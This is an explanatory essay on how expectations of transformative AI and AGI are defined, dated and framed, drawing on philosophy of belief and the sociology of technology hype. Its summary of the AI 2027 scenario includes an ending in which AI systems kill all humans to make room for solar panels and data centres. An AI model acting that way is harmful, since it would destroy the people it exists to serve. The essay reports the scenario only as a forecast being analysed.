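# How expectations of transformative AI are framed, and when the framing functions as belief

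## What people expect from transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many company leaders, philosophers and government officials expect it, some of them within a few years. They disagree about whether it will make people rich or kill them, and many others think the expectation is mistaken. Critics separately complain that talk about the coming AI works more like a religion or a sales pitch than a forecast. This complaint is about the speakers and how they hold their claims, so whether the AI arrives on schedule does not settle whether the complaint is correct.

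### The terms

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly the cost of human staff, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. The definition depends on the AI's effect on the world, not on whether it is conscious or resembles a human mind.

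Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser complained in 2019 that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and he wrote *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* to clarify it. Business usage probably added to the confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that consultants were already calling AI transformative for its effects on companies, which fall far short of a second industrial revolution.

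Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work, but there is no agreement on which people or which work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI with a well-educated adult. It uses a standard theory from intelligence testing to divide cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AI reached the threshold years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, because a system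 that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of such definitions and finds that they lead to different conclusions about the same systems.

Karnofsky thought that anything deserving the name AGI would very probably be transformative as well. But AI could be transformative without being AGI. For example, a system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify.

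Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is a more distant prospect. Some forecasters treat it as a separate milestone, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which dates it separately from the full automation of programming.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when some stated level of AI will arrive. A careful timeline gives probabilities by date, as Karnofsky did in 2016 when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. A single year is less informative, partly because it could be either the most likely year or the median. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and several co-authors published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The title refers to the year Kokotajlo had thought most likely for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build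 better AI systems at growing speed. By then his median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened, had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Framing is the choice of words, comparisons and omissions that presents a claim in one light rather than another. It need not involve anything false, since someone can frame a test result by quoting only one of two genuine scores. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) observes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that both scores are genuine, but that the lower comes closer to measuring the model, while the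 higher measures a tuned system built around it.

### How a definition moves the date

Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, show how wording changes what counts as general AI. Anthony (2020) opened the looser one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its tasks must all be "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" (Metaculus, 2023). The stricter question drops the word "weakly" and uses tasks "completable by at least some humans". Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces its text in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both definitions require a single software system to pass every task on the list.

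| | Looser definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation test | A Turing test (passing for human in conversation) at the level of an old contest's silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to catch the machine out |
| Other requirements include | A good score on school-leavers' mathematics | Assembling a model car by robot; high exam and coding scores |
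| Median forecast, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the second half of 2026, the median dates under the two definitions were about three years and two months apart, down from more than five and a half years a year earlier. Nearly all of the narrowing came from the stricter question, whose median moved about two and a half years earlier, while the looser one shifted by six weeks. The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has moved again since, and after 10 November 2026 it showed 15 April 2030. The stricter question's robot requirement probably accounts for a large part of the gap. Longterm Wiki, in a summary written with the models of 2024 and 2025 in mind, lists robotics among the areas where AI lagged furthest behind the stricter criteria.

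A person who says "AGI by 2027" and another who says "not before 2030" may therefore have no disagreement about the technology. Their views may also be closer than they sound because the uncertainty is larger than the gap between the dates. Metaculus gave a range of March 2028 to October 2036 around the stricter median of November 2030.

Sometimes, though, a date moves because the speaker has changed his mind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is among the most demanding definitions. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. By June his estimate was three to five years, and in October it was two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

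### What the expectation contains

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. This split comes before any argument over whether the change would be good. In their account, it depends mostly on questions that knowledge of today's AI can't settle: whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict a technology, and what shape long-run technological progress takes.

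The most optimistic expectation among transformationalists is abundance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has announced an "intelligence age" in which wonders become routine and then expected. Writing in The Immanent Frame in August 2026, the scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns compares his words with similar ones from the investor Marc Andreessen and from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. She finds that, despite their differences in tone, all three say humanity is entering, or has just entered, a distinct next stage. Hassabis expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade.

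Kokotajlo warns of catastrophe. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the ending where people keep control of the AI systems, power becomes concentrated among a few dozen technology magnates and American officials. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In November 2026, they published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

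Others mainly expect a race between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also once worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would decide military power, so the United States has to reach it before China does. The AI Futures Project shares much of this premise but recommends a different response. In its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

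Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, expects AGI to blend into the growth already under way, much as earlier technologies did, rather than sharply accelerate it. He thinks people looking back may be unable to find a turning point.

Some people don't believe transformative AI is coming. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat the promise of general machine intelligence as hype that serves the companies selling the products.

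One person can hold several of these views at once. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all kept building AI after signing the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Where the idea came from

Expectations of transformative AI predate the technology. Fisher and Severini recount that in the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output. He expected technology to advance faster and faster until, no later than 2025, its pace looked like "a straight line to infinity". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of an approaching "singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine.

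In a 1993 paper for NASA, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that ever-faster technological progress, the intelligence explosion and human rivalry were pushing history towards a singularity. Rivalry was the new part of his argument. Vinge reasoned that whoever built a superintelligent machine first would gain so much that people would stop at nothing to do it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a large audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted that any single technology levels off, but argued that each successor improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He put the merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s and called it humanity's destiny, which is one reason critics began to talk about religion.

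The term AGI came from a much smaller circle. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper on military technology, but almost nobody noticed. Around 2001 Shane Legg, who had recently finished a master's degree, suggested it again as the title for a book by researchers who felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean spam filters and chess programs. Some years later Gubrud claimed priority in an online discussion, and the group had no idea who he was, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Ben Goertzel, another member of the circle, told Musser that at the time, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

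Money began to move AGI beyond the specialists and enthusiasts who had discussed it. Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google later bought it for about $500 million. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and later adopted a charter centered on AGI. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to the general public. The statement on extinction risk from AI came out in May 2023, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General was citing it as a reason to govern AI globally.

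### What AI can do in December 2026

By December 2026, AI models can write software, operate computers, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and work for days on a mixed professional task. GPT-6 Astra, released three months earlier, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3. In September OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Astra does worse on messier work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office procedures. Working alone, it can complete 12-hour jobs half the time, but only 70-minute jobs 80% of the time. A San Francisco shop run entirely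 by an AI lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave too freely.

### Forecast, creed or pitch

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced GPT-6 Astra to journalists with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this reply as an admission that AGI is a marketing term, which Altman had come close to calling it not long before. But Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating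 Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

Brockman's remarks, made while launching a product, could equally well report what he thinks is true of a machine or express loyalty to a mission. Outsiders have tended to choose the reading that fits what they already believed. The philosopher Émile Torres calls the outlook a "secular religion". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Unlike most people who argue about this, Toner had observed some of them closely. What kind of attitude do such claims express, and how could an outsider find out?

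## How to tell whether a claim is believed

A public claim about AI, such as Greg Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era", can be at least four things. It can be a factual belief, an attitude that changes with the evidence, can't be adopted at will, and guides action in every setting. It can be a religious credence, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen's term for an attitude that expresses group identity, guides action only in some settings, and resists evidence. It can be a strategic statement, made for its effect on investors, rivals, staff or regulators, whether or not the speaker believes it. Or it can be a performative expectation, which helps bring about or prevent what it describes because people act on it.

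A claim can fit several of these categories at once. Factual belief and religious credence are ways of holding a claim in mind, while "strategic" describes the speaker's purpose and "performative" describes the claim's effect on other people. A founder may honestly expect AGI within two years, say so on stage because investors are listening, and raise the money that makes that timeline feasible. It would be fair to call this founder a salesman, but that wouldn't settle whether the founder believes the claim.

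A religious credence is harder to recognise than insincerity, because the person who has it is sincere and would normally call it a belief.

### Two attitudes under one word

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, separates the content of a thought from the attitude a person takes to it. For example, Bob may believe that coffee is acidic while Jennifer merely hypothesises it. Van Leeuwen argues that the word "belief" covers two attitudes, factual belief and religious credence, much as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals. In one of his examples, a history student who misread the textbook could factually believe that Mao's policies did not cause famine, while a committed Maoist could hold the same claim as a religious credence. So the wording of a claim doesn't reveal the attitude behind it, and a claim can be a religious credence without mentioning gods.

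In this theory, one of the three properties of factual beliefs is that they guide behaviour in every setting where their content is relevant. Van Leeuwen's beliefs about Napoleon do not normally affect how he orders pizza, but they would if the shop gave a discount for Napoleon trivia. Imagining guides behaviour only in some settings, such as a game. In one experiment, adults playing picnic with children really bit into a piece of Playdough that was standing in for a cookie. The children were startled, which suggests they had known all along that it was Playdough. Religious attitudes often resemble imagining more than factual belief. When researchers questioned the Vezo of Madagascar about a dead person, those who had heard a story with a ritual setting were more likely to say that the dead can still see or think than those who had heard a plain description of a corpse.

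Factual beliefs also supply background assumptions for other kinds of thinking, such as imagining. Van Leeuwen calls this cognitive governance. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's David falling off a boat will also imagine it sinking, because they believe that marble sinks. But imagining this doesn't lead them to believe that the real statue has sunk. Religious credences govern other thinking much less. The Itza' Maya profess that some people turn into animals, yet they don't worry that the meat they eat might come from a person.

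Finally, contrary evidence tends to extinguish factual beliefs, even when people would like to keep them. In 1999 many people believed that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium because of how databases stored dates. Little went wrong, and the belief disappeared. Van Leeuwen contrasts this with doomsday cults, whose members often keep their cluster of beliefs after the predicted day has passed. The comparison is slightly unfair, because programmers had spent years fixing the date problem, which is probably part of the reason so little went wrong. The warning was partly a self-defeating performative expectation, so the quiet New Year did not show that it had been wrong when people first gave it.

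Religious credences also have properties of their own. People who act on one think that doing so makes their action good. They also elaborate on their credences freely. In 1741, for example, the preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was angrier with many living people than with many already in hell, which nothing in the Bible implies. And they take new credences from special authorities, people whom the community reveres for their character or has appointed to a sacred role. A congregation may dismiss its pastor over an extramarital affair, but a company probably wouldn't dismiss a computer consultant for one. In a study of people leaving cults, a conflict of values, such as discovering that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

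Van Leeuwen developed the theory in the 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe*. Eric Schwitzgebel's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out its four contrasts. Factual belief is involuntary, vulnerable to evidence, active in all settings and in charge of other attitudes, while religious credence has none of these features. According to the book, people have religious credences because these mark them as members of a group. Weak evidence helps, because if the facts compelled everyone to accept the Trinity, accepting it would no longer distinguish Christians from anybody else.

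### Levy's reply, and what survives it

The philosopher Neil Levy (2017), in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, denies that a second attitude is needed. Ordinary beliefs also guide people in some contexts and not in others, which he explains by saying that some ideas are harder to think with. In a shorter statement of the argument, Levy (2017) points out that people who have studied evolution at college often reason about nature in ways that conflict with it. They accept the theory but find it difficult to picture. Someone who forgets about God from Monday to Saturday might likewise believe in God but find the idea hard to think with.

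Van Leeuwen's response, *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, compares two models of the inconsistent believer. In Levy's model, the believer is like a physicist who doesn't use the equation for falling bodies to catch a ball because the calculation is too slow. In the model Van Leeuwen prefers, the believer is like a child who treats a red block as a cookie until the game ends. His best evidence comes from Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco who chose how much to give to charity. All of those who answered while the call to prayer was audible picked the most generous option, compared with fewer than half of those who answered in the twenty minutes after it. Levy's model makes this drop hard to explain, because the idea that God is watching is easy to apply and doesn't become harder within twenty minutes.

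This seems to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't establish a separate attitude. Levy (2024) observes in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that much of the evidence shows only that religious people act on their beliefs when something reminds them of those beliefs. The same happens with plain facts: many people who know that exercise prolongs life start exercising after a visit to the doctor and stop within a few months.

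Levy's later arguments are more useful for judging claims about AI. He thinks people often fail to act on real beliefs because those beliefs have little content. A layperson who believes in evolution may know little more than that all life has a common ancestor, and very little follows from that for daily life. Levy also argues, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, that stubbornness can be reasonable. People who take a belief from experts are often right to ignore arguments against it, on the assumption that the experts have already considered them. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, more than 10,000 people wrote in to mock it, some with doctorates in mathematics. They had all the evidence they needed to solve the puzzle, but they would have done better to defer to her.

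Other professed beliefs are insincere. Researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters picked the visibly smaller Trump crowd, presumably to show support. Another team repeated a survey in which 4% of Americans had reported swallowing bleach against COVID-19. No such reports remained after the team excluded people who had clicked by mistake, people who had swallowed cleaning products by accident, and people who also made claims such as having died of a heart attack.

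Schwitzgebel adds that low confidence could explain why people pray for a cure and also see a doctor, without assuming insincerity or a second kind of attitude. They can't be certain that prayer works, but they could be 75% confident. He also doubts that people keep two separate "maps" of the world as calmly as the theory implies. Nobody minds imagining a young earth while believing in an old one, but most people who profess a young earth feel obliged to reject the geology. He suspects that most attitudes to large questions fall between the two types. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in *Religious credence is not factual belief*, a commentary on the original paper, gives the example of a rain dance, whose failure is easy to see.

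Both philosophers now accept that some sincere professions aren't beliefs, which is a narrower claim than a theory of religion. Levy thinks that some followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about Satanic abusers in high office, began by playing at it and forgot they were playing. His commentary on the 2023 book, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), attributes "many (but far from all)" of the mismatches to content. Nobody knows how common the remaining cases are, and Schwitzgebel notes that Van Leeuwen offers no systematic figures even for religion. Inaction and stubbornness are poor evidence of a creed until someone has ruled out thin content, deference, low confidence and insincerity. Claims about AGI are especially prone to this problem because they are vague, uncertain and, for most people, borrowed from experts.

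### What makes something a religion

Critics who call the expectation of AGI a religion usually make a broader claim than Van Leeuwen's, and what they mean depends on how they define religion. Substantive definitions are based on what people believe in. The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings, and later versions refer to gods or the supernatural. Few expectations of AI would meet such a definition, because a superintelligent machine would run on chips and electricity, even if it had powers that people used to attribute to gods.

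Functional definitions of religion are based on what beliefs and practices do for people. In 1912, the sociologist Émile Durkheim emphasised how sacred things bind people into a moral community, and others have defined religion by its answers to the ultimate problems of life. These definitions can include traditions without a creator god, such as some forms of Buddhism, but they can also include many other groups. A nationalist party gives its members meaning, fellowship and a code of conduct, and a football club or a campaign against AI may do the same. If every strong commitment shared by a group is a religion, calling the expectation of AGI a religion adds little to saying that some people care about it a lot.

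Van Leeuwen tried to take a middle course by not requiring gods, since that would hide what religions with and without them have in common psychologically, and by using special authority to distinguish religious credence from other ideology, including some kinds of nationalism. But Levy notes that Van Leeuwen's 2023 book no longer treats special authority as a marker. Without it, the account needs another way to exclude political parties and football clubs, and group identity can't exclude them because they have strong group identities too. Levy himself thinks religion is "a collection of fragments, rather than a package". If so, it is better to look for particular features, such as reverence for a leader or indifference to evidence, than to argue over whether the whole counts as religion.

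### Five tests

Five tests follow from this debate. They apply to a particular person making a particular claim, because two people can have different attitudes toward the same claim.

1. The claim comes with a statement of what would count against it.
2. Confidence in the claim moves with evidence.
3. People bear costs for it.
4. They make the same claim in private as in public.
5. It governs their action in every setting where it is relevant.

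Speakers should be able to say what would count against their claim, because evidence can't overturn a belief that is compatible with anything that might happen. For "AGI will arrive by 2027", this means defining AGI and saying whether the deadline is the start or the end of the year. If the speaker can't do this, the reason may only be that the claim is vague, but it will then be hard to learn much from how the speaker responds to events.

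A record of dated probabilities should show whether someone's confidence moves with evidence. For someone who relies on experts, the test is whether they change position when those experts do, or when the experts' own record turns out to be bad. Followers are treating a forecaster as a special authority if a scandal in the forecaster's private life would shake their trust more than ten failed forecasts. Levy cautions that following the prestigious isn't irrational in itself, since successful people tend to be right somewhat more often.

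Sacrifices made for a claim are easy to misread. Van Leeuwen argues that martyrdom, a standard proof of real belief, suggests the opposite. A person who had to choose between dying and denying that leaves grow on plants would deny it at once, so dying for a doctrine suggests that it is more than an ordinary belief. A large sacrifice is a convincing sign of loyalty because it is large. Risking a loss is better evidence of belief when the risk makes sense only if the claim is true, as with a bet. Either kind of loss counts against the statement being purely strategic, unless the speaker expects the audience to make up for it.

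The most direct way to detect a strategic claim is to compare public statements with private ones, such as internal memos, or with testimony under oath. This works less well for a creed, which people may repeat just as warmly among friends. Asking people about the creed doesn't help much, because the question itself can feel like a test of loyalty. Van Leeuwen compares this to opening a refrigerator to find out whether the light is always on. The better evidence is what people say and do when they don't think anyone is checking their commitment.

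The last test is closest to Van Leeuwen's original idea, and it applies only to relevant decisions. A belief about AGI ought to affect whether someone takes out a thirty-year mortgage or which career they choose, though someone who thinks the chance of AGI is only 20% may sensibly change very little.

| | Factual belief | Religious credence | Purely strategic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would count against it | The person can usually name something | Often nothing definite | As vague as the audience allows |
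| Response to evidence | Confidence rises and falls | Little change | Changes with the speaker's interests |
| Costs | Worth paying only if the claim is true | Worth paying to show loyalty | Avoided, or recovered from the audience |
| Private and public | The same | The same among fellow members | Different |
| Where it governs action | Wherever it is relevant | In the group's own settings | In front of the audience |

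People will rarely fit a column exactly. Van Leeuwen describes an "extremist credence", which doesn't respond to evidence but guides a person's actions in every setting. Somebody with one would pass the tests on costs and action but fail the one on evidence, so no single result is enough to tell whether a claim is believed. Performative expectations have no column because they depend on what listeners do, and any of the three attitudes can produce them.

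### "AGI will arrive by 2027"

Suppose an investor, a researcher and a government minister each say in December 2026 that AGI will arrive before the end of 2027.

The investor's fund has written down what would count against the claim, which is the deadline passing without a system able to do the work of a typical office employee. She has raised her stated probability after strong models and lowered it after weak ones. She has also put most of her savings into AI companies, but those shares can rise merely because other people expect AGI, so her holdings show that she expects the enthusiasm to last. A wager that paid only if AGI arrived would be better evidence that she believes the claim itself. She gives the chance as 35% in a private letter to her partners, but left the number out on television. Her fund is still buying office blocks on twenty-year leases. She probably has a factual belief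 that the chance is about one in three, and makes a strategic statement when she presents it as a certainty.

The researcher works at an AI company and can name the exact tests a system would have to pass. He moved his forecast back by a year when a training run disappointed him and forward again after the next one, much as Daniel Kokotajlo has publicly moved dates in both directions. He says the same to his family as to his colleagues. He gave up a university post to join the company, but that evidence is ambiguous because the company pays better and his friends there admire the decision. He has also stopped paying into his pension, which is stronger evidence because nobody at work knows about it. All of this points to a factual belief, but he is also helping to build the system whose arrival he is forecasting. Van Leeuwen doubts that an estimate of one's own future behaviour, based largely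 on preferences, is a factual belief. When the head of a laboratory says "we will have AGI by 2027", the sentence is partly a forecast and partly an intention, and people are expected to stand by their intentions in a way they aren't with forecasts.

The minister took the sentence from a briefing and can't say what AGI is. She repeats it at technology summits and in a speech opening a data centre, while her government's employment forecasts for 2030 assume that nothing unusual will happen. She may be reciting a creed or a slogan, but she may also sincerely defer to advisers who never told her what would follow from the claim, and another department may write the forecasts. It would help to know whether she drops the date when her advisers do, and whether she argues for it in cabinet when doing so would hurt her politically, for example by proposing an unpopular tax to pay for mass unemployment.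 If she keeps the date after the advisers have abandoned it, and repeats it only at summits, a creed or a slogan becomes a much better explanation than deference.

### Why the attitude does not settle the truth

None of these results would show whether AGI will arrive by 2027. For Van Leeuwen, a claim's truth depends on how its content relates to the world, not on the attitude someone takes toward it. He mentions a woman who missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 and went on believing that Thatcher was alive, which was an ordinary belief but a false one. Conversely, a devotee could take the date 2027 from a revered founder, ignore every setback and turn out to be right.

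Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Similarly, if somebody proved that expectations of AGI descend from Christian hopes for the end of the world, this would explain why the idea appeals to people, but it would have no bearing on whether AGI arrives.

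The way people came to a claim does affect how much their saying it should count as evidence. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of a claim after hearing a statement:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose a listener starts with a 30% probability that AGI will arrive by 2027, which is odds of 3 to 7. A well-informed researcher would be 80% likely to announce that date if it were right and 40% likely if it were wrong. Because the announcement is twice as likely if the date is right, hearing it doubles the listener's odds to 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. Now suppose the listener learns that the researcher would have announced 2027 whatever the evidence. The announcement is then equally likely whether the date is right or wrong, so the probability returns to 30%. It doesn't fall below that,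 because the announcement is not evidence against the date either. Critics who show that a forecast works as a creed have therefore removed one reason for believing it, but the other evidence about the date still has to be weighed.

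## How the sociology of hype explains expectations

Since the early 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied performative expectations, which people help to fulfil or defeat by acting on them, mostly outside AI. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe their approach as looking at the future instead of into it. They study how people use talk about a technology's future to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, and don't try to predict whether the technology will work. In this literature, hype usually means exaggerated promises that attract attention and money as they spread.

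### How a promise becomes a requirement

The field's basic mechanism comes from Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), which argued that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente traced this through three cases of increasing size. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations set the agenda of a research project and protected it. A community formed around membrane technology because it might one day work. The largest case was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

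The process starts with a promise too vague to build from, such as a machine that can do any intellectual task. The promise interests people with money and staff to commit, but they want to know what the technology will do and by when. Its promoters therefore translate the promise into specific functions and milestones. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, explain that these define a "protected space", a funded project whose members can work for a time without a finished product. Inside the project, the milestones become the agenda, and researchers have to make the technology do what they once said it could do.

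By this stage, the promise is hard to abandon. The company has hired specialists and bought equipment, the funders have defended the project to their own superiors, and competitors may have started similar projects for fear of being left behind. People can carry on without much confidence in the technology because each has reason to worry about being the one who stops. When results arrive, people compare them with the milestones, then strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the cycle starts again. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between promise and technology may shrink over several rounds, but doesn't always.

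OpenAI has been through something like a full cycle, in which it made a promise, turned it into a requirement, and later dropped the requirement. Its 2018 charter promised AGI that would benefit all of humanity. Its partnership with Microsoft then gave the promise a commercial form. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that the two companies defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was still making the promise in September 2026, by which time, according to Greg Brockman, the term no longer triggered anything in the contract.

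### Moore's law

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling expectation. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since the first integrated circuit, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years, which fitted the industry's pace better, according to imec's *Moore's law*.

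Disco and van der Meulen (2009) attribute the success of Moore's law to how people in industry, science and government used it. These people judged their own and each other's results against the predicted values, and directed their efforts towards reaching them. The way people make chips doesn't itself explain why progress kept to the predicted schedule.

The chip industry needed a shared target because no single organisation did all the work. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* describes how Intel, which Moore later co-founded, left long-range research to larger firms such as IBM and RCA. Other chipmakers then left it to equipment suppliers, universities and governments. These organisations depended on one another but could see little of one another's work. A supplier deciding what machine to build for a chip several years away could use Moore's law to guess what everybody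 else would have ready by then. The industry eventually wrote the target into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

Moore did much to bring this about. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) presents the law as a tool he designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. The law was at once a forecast, a sales argument and a performative expectation. Moore later said he grew comfortable with the name once the law had become "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

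It is harder to say how much of the progress Moore's law caused. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, where that remark appears, asks whether the improvement was inevitable. Mollick (2006) finds the praise for the law's accuracy odd, given its record. Moore also revised the law in 1975, and a target revised along the way will look more accurate afterwards than an unchanged forecast.

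A trend can even hold when few people believe in it. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a curve that pointed to a Moon landing decades earlier than experts thought possible. Even enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke did not expect one until about 2000, but American astronauts landed in 1969. Kelly leaves open whether the curve was self-fulfilling, but it is hard to see how it could have been if almost nobody was acting on it.

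Belief is also not enough to make a promise come true. In the early 1990s, many researchers thought that genetically modified pigs would soon supply organs for human patients, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. The promise even affected who regulated the work. An official told Brown and Michael that the supervisory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everyone was expecting whole organs, not brain cells. Researchers had hoped that the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ was the only serious barrier, but they then found further immune barriers. Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a patient in 2022.

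### Who is certain, and what they imagine

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people who use a technology can trust it more than the people who know it best. His best-known case is the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them, while the people who relied on the figures saw only the result and were more confident. Opponents had their own reasons for doubt. Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers, attacked claims about missile accuracy as a presidential candidate in 1964. On a graph of uncertainty, the users are in a dip between the makers and the opponents, which gives the trough its name.

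Brown and Michael saw part of this pattern when they asked people about stem cells, which were then replacing pig organs as the main hope of transplant medicine. A senior biotechnology researcher predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon, who was further from the laboratory work, thought they would move quickly because they were less of an offence against nature. The set of interviews was small, and the pattern is complicated by the fact that scientists raising money speak with great confidence about results that they treat cautiously at the bench. Brown and Michael suggest that such scientists switch between the roles of researcher and entrepreneur and need not feel any contradiction.

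The heads of AI companies occupy both roles, so their distance from the research is a poor guide to how certain they will sound. The trough also concerns how certain people are, which is easy to confuse with how serious they are. Helen Toner described to Congress scientists who take AGI seriously, but they may still be very unsure when it will arrive.

The sociologist Jens Beckert asks how people make economic decisions when they can't calculate the odds. An investor in a new technology can't work out the return from past data, so she imagines a particular future and acts as if it were going to happen. Beckert calls this a fictional expectation. It resembles fiction because she acts as if it were true before she can support it, though she may well turn out to be right.

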